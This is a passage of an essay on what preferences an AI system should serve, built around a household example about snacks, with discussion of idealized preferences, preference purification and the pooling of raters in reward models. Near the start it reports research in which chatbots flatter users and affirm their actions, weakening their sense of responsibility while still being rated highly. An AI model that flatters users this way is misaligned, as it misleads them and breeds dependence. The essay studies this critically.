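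A thumbs-up is something a person says, so this case shows that asking people can also mislead a system. The ratings may have been accurate about whether users liked the responses. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports that participants still rated the agreeable models as higher in quality, so collecting more ratings of this kind wouldn't correct the problem.

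Later that year, OpenAI said it was improving how it measured usefulness over the long term, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. That is probably better, but OpenAI still has to decide which of a person's reactions to trust. It also had a standard that didn't come from the ratings, because its published rules for model behavior explicitly discourage sycophancy. Ana's system has no such rule about crisps, and she could give every bag a thumbs-up and still mean what she writes on Sunday.

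Users' attachment to GPT-4o was just as hard to interpret. OpenAI later replaced the model with GPT-5. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, the company assumed that nearly everyone would welcome the upgrade and overlooked the bond that some users had formed with GPT-4o. That bond might mean that the model had been good for them, or that they had become too dependent on it.

### When choices work better than instructions

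Watching people can still work better than asking them, particularly when they find their tastes hard to describe. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They then made 13 new choices themselves, and any of these decisions, theirs or the agent's, could determine their bonus. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received only a subject's past choices, and another received only the written instructions.

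The agent given the subject's past choices correctly predicted 74 percent of the new ones, compared with 71 percent for the agent given the instructions. An agent given no information about the subject scored 65 percent. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory, but not if they came from the easy ones.

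The instructions did worse largely because people struggled to write them. When Claude wrote a description of each subject's preferences from their past choices, an agent using that description scored 73 percent. Subjects also had trouble judging which of the two agents represented them better. Among those whose agents scored differently, only 56 percent picked the more accurate one to act for them, which is not significantly better than guessing. For someone like Ana, who may not be able to say how salty she likes her snacks, a system could learn more from a few well-chosen tests than from a paragraph she wrote.

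However, Ellis and Huang measured success by how well each agent predicted further choices. That makes sense if the agent's job is to choose as the person would, but it can't show which source better tracks what the person wants. Suppose a subject writes that she wants the highest average payment, then takes a worse lottery because she is drawn to its top prize. The agent that follows her instructions scores lower whether her choice was a lapse or showed that she likes big prizes more than she admits.

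This worry applies to the actual results, because past choices had their largest advantage among subjects whose decisions often departed from expected utility theory. Such a person might prefer a certain prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller one. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the theory the preference shouldn't change. If the reversal is a mistake, the agent with the past choices gained some of its advantage by predicting mistakes. The agent deserves the credit if the person reasonably places a special value on certainty, but its scores would be the same in both cases.

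Meta judged its model by survey answers, while Ellis and Huang judged their agents by choices, so each test favored the source that was also used to define correctness. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when what they say and what they do differ because of temptation or a wish to look good. Their lotteries involved little of either, unlike the case of Ana's cupboard.

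### Who decides which source to trust?

If Ana enjoys her crisps and uses her Sunday notes to record what she thinks she ought to want, the system should trust the evening tally. If she takes the crisps out of habit and her notes express what she wants, it should trust the notes. The right choice depends on her motives, which neither source shows. The builders therefore need a view about what her motives are and which ones should count before they can choose.

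AI models already have default ways of weighing past choices against instructions. When agents were given both sources and the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang, who ran the test, think this may reflect how the companies train their models. Ana might therefore get more fruit from one company's model than from another's, though nothing about her had changed.

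The builders could let Ana decide. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) warn that systems designed to help people flourish can become paternalistic. They want users to be able to authorize a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, instead of having someone else set those goals. This is a good safeguard, but Ana has to give her authorization at a particular time. She might tell the system on Sunday to ignore her requests for crisps, then tell it on Tuesday evening to ignore that instruction. A rule that Sunday's instruction stands for the week would settle the matter, but only by giving what she wanted on Sunday priority over what she wants on Tuesday.

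Further evidence could make one reading of Ana more plausible. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterward they used Facebook 22 percent less than before and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. The builders could try something similar by keeping crisps out of Ana's house for a month and asking how she felt. Surveys measure happiness imperfectly, but if her answer decides which of her preferences the system should follow, the preference-based target relies on the kind of evidence a hedonic target would need.

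## Correct preferences for ignorance and error

Whether Ana's system follows her evening preferences or her Sunday ones, it may be acting on a preference that rests on a mistake. She may reach for crisps because every peach she ever bought was hard and sour, and she may ask for fruit because an article told her something false about salt. People can want things that won't benefit them, or not want things that would. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives an example of each: a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail, and someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire for it.

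Nearly everyone who treats preferences as a guide to a person's good uses idealized preferences, meaning what people would want if they were better informed, more reflective or otherwise improved. Sobel traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who proposed ranking two options by which one people fully acquainted with both prefer, and counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Hare among its later supporters. Tomasik notes that most versions of preference utilitarianism also use idealized preferences. They do so because satisfying people's actual preferences can harm them. If Ana had an allergy she didn't know about and kept asking for the food that triggered it, a system that bought the food would satisfy her preferences and make her ill.

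### Four ways to idealize Ana

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, which show in their behavior, from their true ones. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagined an improved version of a person as an adviser who considers what the actual person should want. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for an extremely capable AI system. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel filtered people's choices without imagining an improved version of the person.

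| Procedure | What changes in Ana | What stays fixed | What the system reads off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsanyi's true preferences | She has all the relevant facts, reasons with the greatest care and is in a good state of mind for choosing | Whatever in her tastes doesn't depend on error | What she would then prefer |
| Railton's adviser | She gains unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of herself and her surroundings | The real Ana and her circumstances, which the adviser considers | What the adviser would want the real Ana to want |
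| Coherent extrapolated volition | She knows more, thinks faster, is more the person she wishes she were, and has developed further alongside other people | Her present wishes about how she should change | What she and others would want, where their wishes agree |
| Bernheim and Rangel's filter | Nothing | Her actual choices | The rankings that her choices agree on, once the planner has removed suspect ones |

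Railton uses an adviser because an improved person may have different needs from the real one. An Ana who knew what was in every food in the shop would not need labels, but the real Ana does. If we inferred the real Ana's interests from what the improved Ana wants for herself, we would commit what philosophers call the conditional fallacy. As *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains, Railton tries to avoid it by asking what the improved person would want if she were about to return to the real one's position.

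Even so, the adviser's answer is hard to specify. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, distinguishes four readings of Railton's view and finds three inadequate. One difficulty is that an adviser can't want Ana to have a desire that would be irrational for her. The adviser may know that Ana would love durian, a fruit with a foul smell, but the real Ana knows only the smell. Shemmer concludes that an account of what it is rational for her to want has to specify how she could rationally come to want it. The correction procedure would then have to include a route to the desire, such as tasting a piece at a friend's house or reading a convincing review.

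On Railton's view, what is good for Ana is still a matter of fact. Zhuang (2025) criticizes the account in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, but notes that it makes such values consist of natural facts, independent of anyone's opinion. If that is right, builders who can't work out the adviser's answer don't know a fact about Ana, much as they might not know her blood pressure.

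Yudkowsky's procedure gives Ana's own wishes a larger role, since it makes her more like the person she wishes she were. But on Sunday she may wish she had more self-discipline, and on Tuesday evening she may wish she worried less about food.

Bernheim and Rangel's filter stays closest to behavior. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, each choice situation consists of the objects on offer and "ancillary conditions", which may affect the choice but which the planner treats as irrelevant to how good the objects are. If a person prefers one object to another under all ancillary conditions, the planner respects that ranking. If the preference changes with the conditions, the planner accepts that there is no ranking. To get more rankings, the planner can exclude situations that impaired the person's ability to pay attention,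 process information or carry out a decision.

Suppose the builders treat the time and place of Ana's decisions as ancillary. She mostly picks crisps at the cupboard and mostly asks for fruit at her desk, so the filter gives no ranking of the two. The filter ranks fruit higher if the builders delete the evenings because she is tired then, and crisps higher if they delete the Sundays because she can't imagine at her desk how hungry she will be. It uses only choices she really made, but the result depends on which ones the builders delete. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the same objection to all such corrections, which is that someone has to decide which conditions are ancillary or what counts as full information, and a ranking of options isn't enough to settle either question.

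### Wants that nobody acts on

The other three procedures aim at the wants of someone who doesn't exist, but that alone needn't make those wants deeply hidden. Ana's complete policy includes what she would choose after reading a label or tasting a ripe peach, because she could be in those situations. Mild corrections therefore belong in the second row of the yardstick.

Unlimited powers of thought are different, because no situation could give them to Ana. Someone would have to rebuild her brain, and her policy covers only the brain she has. An observer with complete physical knowledge could perhaps predict what each rebuilt Ana would want, but would still have to decide which of them were improved versions of Ana rather than different people.

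The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this point by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. He thinks full information would require something closer to this being than to a well-read human. The being wants to fill the world with intricate machinery that computes something the real Carlsmith has no concept for, and it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether the being has seen something precious or has gone badly wrong, and he doubts that there must be an answer. He also asks what an ant would value if it had full information. A galaxy-sized mind that began as an ant seems to have little authority over what is good for ants, and it isn't obvious why humans should be different.

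Carlsmith contrasts people with a robot that has its goal written in a particular place in its code. An observer could learn what the robot wants by reading that goal, without idealizing the robot. Idealization seems necessary for people because their desires, habits and principles are tangled together, with no single place where a goal is written. On this picture, idealization produces a want rather than uncovering an existing one, and a different procedure might produce a different want. Unlike Jupiter's mass, which has a value before anyone measures it, Ana's idealized preference between crisps and fruit may not exist until someone chooses a procedure.

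### Health first or peaches first

The order in which a person learns things can also change the result. Suppose Ana's desire for crisps starts at 7 and her desire for fruit at 4. She doesn't know what salty snacks do to her blood pressure, and she has never eaten a ripe peach. Learning the health facts adds 1 to her desire for fruit, whether she learns them before or after eating a peach. Eating the peach adds 4 if she tries it out of curiosity, but only 1 if she already thinks of fruit as something she ought to eat.

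| | Health facts first | Peach first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | Fruit 4, crisps 7 | Fruit 4, crisps 7 |
| After one lesson | Fruit 5, crisps 7 | Fruit 8, crisps 7 |
| After both lessons | Fruit 6, crisps 7 | Fruit 9, crisps 7 |
| What she ends up wanting | Crisps | Fruit |

Both versions of Ana know the same health facts and have tasted the same peach, so giving her more of that information won't show which version to follow. The numbers in her example are invented, but real preferences are also sensitive to such histories. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when they had no strong preference beforehand, and that the order of survey questions changes the answers.

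A defender of idealization can reply that full information includes the effect of the order in which Ana learns the facts. Suppose the system tells the Ana who got the health facts first about her counterpart. She may decide that a sense of duty spoiled a good peach for her, and change her mind. Or she may think her counterpart was carried away by a novelty. The order wouldn't matter if every order eventually led to the same wants, but nothing guarantees that.

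Averaging over the histories doesn't avoid the choice either. If the builders weight the two orders equally, fruit scores 7.5 and beats crisps. If more than two-thirds of the imagined histories start with the health facts, crisps score higher.

The builders could let Ana pick the procedure. Carlsmith objects that people can be as conflicted about how to reflect as about what to eat. They can also be wrong about which way of reflecting would serve them. If the builders instead ask an improved Ana, they first need to know how to improve her. Her approval of the procedure afterward isn't enough either, because brainwashing could also produce approval. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists, who are then glad they read it.

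Carlsmith allows that some conclusions may hold despite these problems. Hardly any plausible version of him wants to spend his resources on eating bricks, and presumably every version of Ana prefers a ripe peach to a rotten one. A system could act confidently where the versions agree. Tomasik finds it troubling that different procedures may give very different results, but thinks it is better to pick a plausible one than to give up on idealization. That is reasonable advice for a developer who has to release a system, but the choice of procedure is then a normative assumption that determines what Ana eats in this example.

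### Why idealize at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, challenges philosophers who hold that desires make things good for people, but who appeal to the desires people would have if they were better informed. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if Ana's desires determine what is good for her, there is no independent truth for a better-informed Ana to track. Enoch suspects that these philosophers idealize to patch their theory, because actual desires give implausible results.

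Builders could do the same without noticing, because someone convinced that Ana should eat more fruit will probably find it natural to start with the peach.

Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the real thing. If Ana turns down peaches because she imagines them as hard and sour, she is rejecting the peaches she imagines. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the taster's palate between flavors, keep hunger constant and vary the order, all without needing a view about which flavor should win.

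This is a good answer to the charge of rigging, at least for ice cream. Testers can rinse away the taste of toothpaste because they know it isn't part of the ice cream. It is harder to say whether Ana's sense of duty distorts the taste of the peach or belongs to what eating fruit is like for her. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Builders have an easier task than the philosophers in one respect, because they only have to say why a corrected want is a better target than an uncorrected one, without claiming that idealized wants make anything good. Sobel gives them a reason to prefer the corrected want.

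However, the best defense of idealization makes facts about experience part of a preference-based target. Sobel says that the facts an idealized person needs include an accurate impression of what each option would feel like. A chemical analysis of a peach, for example, wouldn't give Ana an informed preference about peaches. Sidgwick had required a perfect forecast that was "emotional as well as intellectual". The philosopher David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination, not complete knowledge, but that is also a requirement about what experiences are like.

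### Knowing what a life would be like

Ana can find out about a peach by eating one, but many choices are between whole ways of living. Sobel himself had argued in 1994 that nobody could perfectly forecast all their possible first kisses, because after experiencing several they could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it, so no single informed self could appreciate all the lives open to someone. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) adds that some experiences, such as having a first child, can't be known in advance and change what a person cares about.

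The same difficulty can arise with food. Once Ana has eaten good peaches for years, she can't go back to enjoying crisps as someone who has never had anything better. If she compares the two lives, she has already been changed by one of them. Making her forget the peaches between trials would restore the old experience, but she would then need to remember that experience accurately while judging the other life.

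Functionalists have a strong reply that the system needs to predict how tasting a peach would change what Ana wants, but doesn't need to know what the peach tastes like. The effects of a taste on later choices are ordinary facts about her brain and behavior. The system could also buy her a peach and observe what she chooses afterward. In such cases, the definition of the target refers to experience, but the system can calculate the target without information about the experience itself.

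That reply works less well when no version of Ana could have all the experiences she needs to compare. The builders would then have to construct her forecast of how a life would feel, and the forecast would be accurate only if the life would feel that way. Some philosophers take the hard problem of consciousness to suggest that the physical and functional facts leave open how something feels. If they are right, those facts also leave open whether the forecast is accurate. Builders may reasonably set this possibility aside, but then they can't use it as an objection to a hedonic target.

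### The cake at the front of the counter

Economists who purify preferences usually treat it as an error when a person's choices shift with irrelevant details, and they try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without such errors. This is a more modest goal than working out what an ideal adviser would recommend, but Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no error-free preferences to reconstruct.

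One of their examples is an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, workers were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks, such as Mars bars, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, so the pattern seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether the mistake was choosing a Mars bar in the afternoon or an apple after lunch. In another experiment, students who had received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Here too, it is unclear which valuation is the error.

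Defenders of purification count a choice as an error if it differs from what the person would choose with complete information, full attention, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues test this definition with the example of Joe, who takes cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do. If that doesn't settle which is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front. Someone with none of Joe's limitations could therefore still choose as Joe does.

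They conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a faultless chooser inside each person whose choices are distorted by human psychology. No psychological theory explains how such a chooser would arrive at its preferences.

A more technical form of purification faces the same objection. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues propose fitting those answers to a model with settings for known biases, such as a stronger reaction to losses than to gains. The doctor resets those settings to the values that expected utility theory implies and uses the corrected model to choose. Ana's system could do the same, but only if its builders assume that the theory is the right standard and that her stronger reaction to losses is a bias rather than something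 she cares about.

The objection doesn't cover every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy the same electricity from a more expensive supplier are probably making a mistake, because price gives an objective ranking of the suppliers. If Ana paid extra for an identical bag of crisps, her system could safely correct her.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, denies that purification requires an inner agent. He describes someone who cares in general about health and appearance, sometimes binges on sugar and deeply regrets it afterward. He thinks these ordinary facts are enough to conclude that the person really prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that this person may also care about small pleasures and spontaneity. In front of the mirror, he regrets eating cake, but if he had been unable to afford cake in the cafeteria,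 he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking him which moment shows his true self doesn't help if his answer depends on where he is when asked.

Hausman seems right that nobody has to believe in an inner chooser. Economists could define purified preferences as what a person would prefer if their preferences were consistent, without saying anything about the process that produces them. But consistency alone doesn't determine what Ana would prefer, since she would be consistent whether she always wanted crisps or always wanted fruit. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result for the approach and finds that its versions differ mainly in whether they infer true preferences by requiring them to be independent of context or by appealing to consumer sovereignty. It is hard to do both in Ana's case, because what she wants in the evenings differs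 from what she wants on Sundays.

### Ways out

Without idealization, an alignment target stays close to what people do, but it counts their mistakes as wants and will sometimes harm the people it is meant to serve. Idealizing preferences makes the target more plausible but harder to observe, and the more builders correct for ignorance and error, the more they have to rely on judgments they can't derive from behavior.

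One way out is to count only some of a person's actual wants. Sobel discusses Donald Hubin's proposal to give authority only to what people want for its own sake, and to use information only to find the best means to it. If Ana takes crisps because she wants a pleasant evening, a system can serve her a peach instead without imagining an improved Ana. This removes many ordinary mistakes, but Ana's choices don't show which things she wants for their own sake. Hubin treats disappointment as a sign that a person never wanted the thing for its own sake, so the system would need to know how Ana feels when she gets what she seemed to want. And if she wants a pleasant evening for its own sake, the system has to find out which snack would be more pleasant, just as it would under a hedonic target.

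Builders could also idealize preferences only lightly. The philosopher Bernard Williams required only that people not have false beliefs, as when someone wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. A system that followed this rule would tell Ana that the article about salt was wrong and then follow her choice. This is probably the best rule for a kitchen, since it prevents the clearest errors and stays within what the real Ana could do. It won't help much if she knows all about crisps and eats them out of habit. It also leaves open when to stop, because one more fact or another day's thought might change her mind again. In practice she has to stop when she runs out of time, but that doesn't show that the choice she had reached was right.

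The remaining option is to let people reflect for themselves. The system offers Ana the peach and the health facts, and she decides what to make of them. The preference she ends up with is then one that someone actually has. Leonard Savage did something like this when he found that his own choices between gambles violated one of his axioms for expected utility. He redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, thought again and decided that one of his choices had been an error. Another person might have decided for themselves to keep the choices and give up the axiom.

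Carlsmith ends up close to this view. He treats imagined better selves as advisers a person may consult, and thinks that accepting their advice is partly a way of shaping oneself rather than discovering who one already was. It would also be safer for Ana to change in many small steps, approving each before taking the next, than to leap to a mind she couldn't recognize.

But an AI system that helps people reflect also influences what they come to want. Kanwal and Tran argue that asking people for their preferences is itself an intervention in how those preferences form. They want alignment to govern that influence, so that people's values change without manipulation and in ways they endorse on reflection. The order of Ana's lessons therefore matters in her real kitchen as well as in an imagined one. If the system puts a ripe peach on the counter on Monday and mentions her blood pressure on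 Thursday, it has chosen the sequence of experiences that leads her to want fruit. Unlike an imagined Ana, she can at least object to that. Meanwhile, the system has to stock the shelf before she has decided what she wants, and what she finds there will be part of what she reflects on.

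## Decide whose preferences count and how strongly

Suppose the system has worked out what Ana wants, and then Ben moves in. The cupboard has room for one more product, either olives (X) or honey (Y), and the system buys whichever has the higher total value for the two of them.

| | Olives (X) | Honey (Y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to Ana | 3 | 1 |
| Value to Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |
| Value to Ben with his numbers tripled | 0 | 3 |
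| New total | 3 | 4 |

Olives win by 3 to 2. But tripling Ben's numbers changes none of his choices, and then honey wins by 4 to 3.

### Choices have no common unit

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from choices between gambles. If Ana is indifferent between getting honey for certain and a one-in-three chance of getting olives, with nothing otherwise, then honey lies a third of the way from nothing to olives on her scale. The system can assign 0 to getting nothing, 1 to honey and 3 to olives, but 10, 30 and 70 would predict the same choices. Her choices therefore don't determine the zero or the unit of her scale.

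Moving Ben's zero is harmless here, because it adds the same amount to both totals. Changing his unit can reverse the decision. If we multiply his numbers by a, the olives lead the honey by

(3 − 1) + a(0 − 1) = 2 − a.

The system should buy olives if a is below 2 and honey if it is above 2. Even Ben's complete policy doesn't determine a, because every positive value fits all the choices he would ever make. Ben can say that he cares a great deal about honey, and Ana can say the same about olives, but Robbins objected that nothing shows whether they mean the same amount.

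Gul and Pesendorfer's minimal standard is that nobody should lose by a change. This avoids comparing people, but it can't settle the choice in Ana's kitchen, since either purchase disappoints somebody. Tomasik gives a starker case, in which a billionaire with no sympathy for others walks past a homeless girl who needs a winter coat. Buying her one fails the standard, because he would rather keep the money. Tomasik concludes that comparing people requires value judgments, and that the gain in moral soundness is worth the loss of objectivity.

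His own argument for counting preferences shows how much depends on those judgments. He imagines a universe with two inhabitants, Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy, who cares only about preventing them. If Dorothy's preference is twice as strong, he says, it is best to prevent the towers. But each would give up anything else for their one goal, so nothing they do could show that her preference is twice as strong.

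### Ways to compare Ana with Ben

A simple fix is to rescale everyone's values so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1. If olives and honey are the only options, the result is a tie. Adding liver pâté can break the tie. If Ana values pâté at −3 and Ben values it at 0, the gap between olives and honey shrinks to a third of Ana's range but still fills the whole of Ben's, so honey wins. If Ana values pâté at 0 and Ben values it at −3, the gap is two thirds of Ana's range and a quarter of Ben's, so olives win. The choice between olives and honey therefore depends on how Ana and Ben feel about an option neither would pick.

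Another method equalizes the variance of each person's values, or how widely they spread around their average. It gives the same three answers in this example, but a single hated product would matter less on a long list. Someone still has to decide which products go on the list and how much weight each one gets.

Neither method requires knowledge of inner states, because each uses a rule about how much influence Ben should have instead of measuring how much he cares. That can be fair, just as it can be fair to give one vote to someone who hardly follows politics. But the rule gives Ben's and Ana's tastes equal weight even if Ben barely notices what he eats and food is one of the main pleasures of Ana's life.

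Harsanyi proposed comparing people through empathy. An observer imagines being Ana, with Ana's tastes, in a house with honey, then imagines being Ben, with his tastes, in a house with olives, and asks which life they would prefer. The observer's choices between gambles over such lives put Ana and Ben on one scale. The philosopher Jacob Barrett (2019) points out that these choices can reflect the observer's own values. A political activist in jail might rather be herself than a corrupt politician at a luxury resort because she despises everything the politician stands for, but that doesn't show that the politician is worse off. An observer who tries to set those values aside has to imagine how each life seems to the person living it, and so relies on inner states.

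The system could also compare how strongly Ana and Ben feel their desires. If a strong desire is one that feels intense, the comparison depends on the same kind of hidden fact as a hedonic target. A functionalist can again judge strength by a desire's effects instead. Tomasik suggests treating a decision as an election among the neurons that push for each action, in which a preference is stronger the wider its winning margin and the more neurons take part. We could get those counts from complete knowledge of both brains, but we would still have to assume that a neuron in Ben's brain deserves the same vote as one in Ana's. Measures of felt desire can also miss what people care about most. Ana feels almost no craving to attend the residents' meeting, yet she is committed to it and would give up a pleasant evening for it.

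### What happens when developers pool people's answers

Companies that train chatbots on human judgments face this problem with thousands of raters. They usually merge the answers into one dataset and fit a single reward model, whose input doesn't show who gave which answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions.

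They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Its developers ask customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 percent of customers have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each, while it is worth 10 to each of the others. The average value is 1.2, so the chatbot should show it. But if customers pick what they prefer, 80 percent choose not to see it, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

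Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another. This gives the same ranking as average utility if hidden context spreads people's values in the same way for every response. In general, though, no algorithm can recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Pooling raters' comparisons also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, since exaggerating can pull the model toward what they want.

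People choose less consistently when they hardly care, so their answers might carry some information about how strong their preferences are. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that this isn't always enough. In its example, 70 percent of people prefer an option slightly, by 1 unit, and 30 percent strongly oppose it. Under the softmax rule, the first group picks the option 73 percent of the time. Even if the second group rejects it every time, the option wins 51 percent of all comparisons, so the standard method favors it. The harm to the second group could be arbitrarily large without changing this result, because they already reject the option every time.

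How much can pooling cost on average? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

where β is the users' rationality, as in the softmax rule. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so for some populations any method will deliver at most about 40 percent of the average utility that was possible. The standard method can do considerably worse, especially when developers keep the trained model close to the original one. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a way of responding that holds up against any rival in head-to-head comparisons, comes close to the limit when β is large.

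These results assume an answer to the question about Ana and Ben. Gölz and colleagues place everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and give all users the same β, so more consistent choices imply a stronger preference. Suppose β is 1, Ana picks olives 88 percent of the time, and Ben picks honey 73 percent of the time. Then the utility gap between the two foods is 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, as in the first two rows of the table, and the system should buy olives. But if Ben's rationality, β, is only a third of Ana's, the same choices imply that his gap is 3, and the system should buy honey. Assuming that everyone is equally rational gives less weight to people who choose less consistently, though some of them may care more.

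A pooled tally doesn't even show what kind of disagreement it contains. Suppose anonymous raters split evenly between two responses. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that the raters could all be answering at random, could belong to two firm camps, or could have no preference but be required to answer. Developers can detect the camps by asking the same people the same question twice. If two different raters disagree half the time and no rater ever changes their answer, all of the disagreement is between people. An option to abstain reveals how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, and their model assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. Even when the method works, it doesn't show which camp cares more.

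*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys other ways to get more information from raters. Under certain assumptions about how people's values produce their choices, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the mix of types in a population. Developers could then aim for something other than the highest total value. For example, one response might be worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but a developer who wants to avoid serving one group at another's expense would choose the first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers currently reduce the votes on each pair of responses to a single majority label, which discards even the size of the majority.

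Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and they did not give the model labels for which criterion applied. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer to a manipulative prompt above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so 25.1 percent of the time. When responses were scored by the low end of their predicted ranges, one version of the new model did so 13.4 percent of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

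Judging by the bottom of the range is a useful safeguard for a chatbot, but it also decides whose view prevails, because it gives most weight to whoever objects. It suits cases where people object that an answer is dangerous. In the Pell Grant case, it could let the wealthy students who find the information annoying decide.

### What has preferences at all?

A mouse takes crisps from Ana's cupboard every night and has never touched the fruit, so its choices show a clearer preference than hers do. Before the builders can weigh anyone's preferences, they have to decide whether the mouse's count, and they can't determine that from its behavior.

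Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees prefers the room at that temperature, and whether opening a window violates its preference. He asks the same about an unplugged computer, a ball that gravity pulls toward the ground, and a knee that jerks when tapped. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) notes that on a purely behavioral reading, every physical system has preferences, and a system that has settled into equilibrium has satisfied them. On that reading, a stone at the bottom of a well would have satisfied its preferences.

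One response is to demand evidence that a system is really pursuing something. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, works this out for cellular automata, simple simulated worlds made of cells that change state according to fixed rules. Nobody labels the agents in such a world in advance. Oesterheld takes any structure, meaning any pattern in a finite set of cells, and asks how probable it is that the structure has a given utility function u as its goal. Bayes' theorem gives

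P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) · P(u) / P(structure).

P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximize u would have chosen this structure. It is high if the structure serves u well and few other structures would serve it as well. A thermostat would score well on keeping a room at 22.5 degrees, because most objects of its size don't do that. It would score badly on increasing entropy, or disorder, which rises almost regardless of what is in the room. P(u) is higher for goals that take fewer symbols to describe, which prevents us from crediting the stone with an elaborate goal of lying exactly where it is.

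The structure's welfare is then the probability-weighted average of all possible utility functions. The target is the sum of this welfare over every structure that ever exists. Oesterheld expects meaningless structures not to affect the sum, since their most probable utility function is indifferent to everything.

The proposal is valuable because it makes the missing assumptions explicit. Oesterheld calls the prior probabilities "ultimately subjective", and the method has to assume that structures are approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior can't supply this kind of assumption about the planner. The method also doesn't fix a unit of utility, so u and 2u describe the same preferences but 2u counts for more in the sum. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and nobody can check because the sum is impossible to compute.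 The sum also seems to count the same person's wants many times over, because it includes overlapping structures. For example, Ana and Ana without her left thumbnail are different sets of cells.

Tomasik gives thermostats a tiny weight, and thinks it is probably better to thwart ten million of them than to let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. The comparison seems reasonable, but it is based on the mouse's suffering or the complexity of its mind, not on how clear its choices are. He also considers companies, which pursue profit much as consumers pursue utility, and is inclined not to care about them apart from the people in them.

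### Twenty AI models choose their own work

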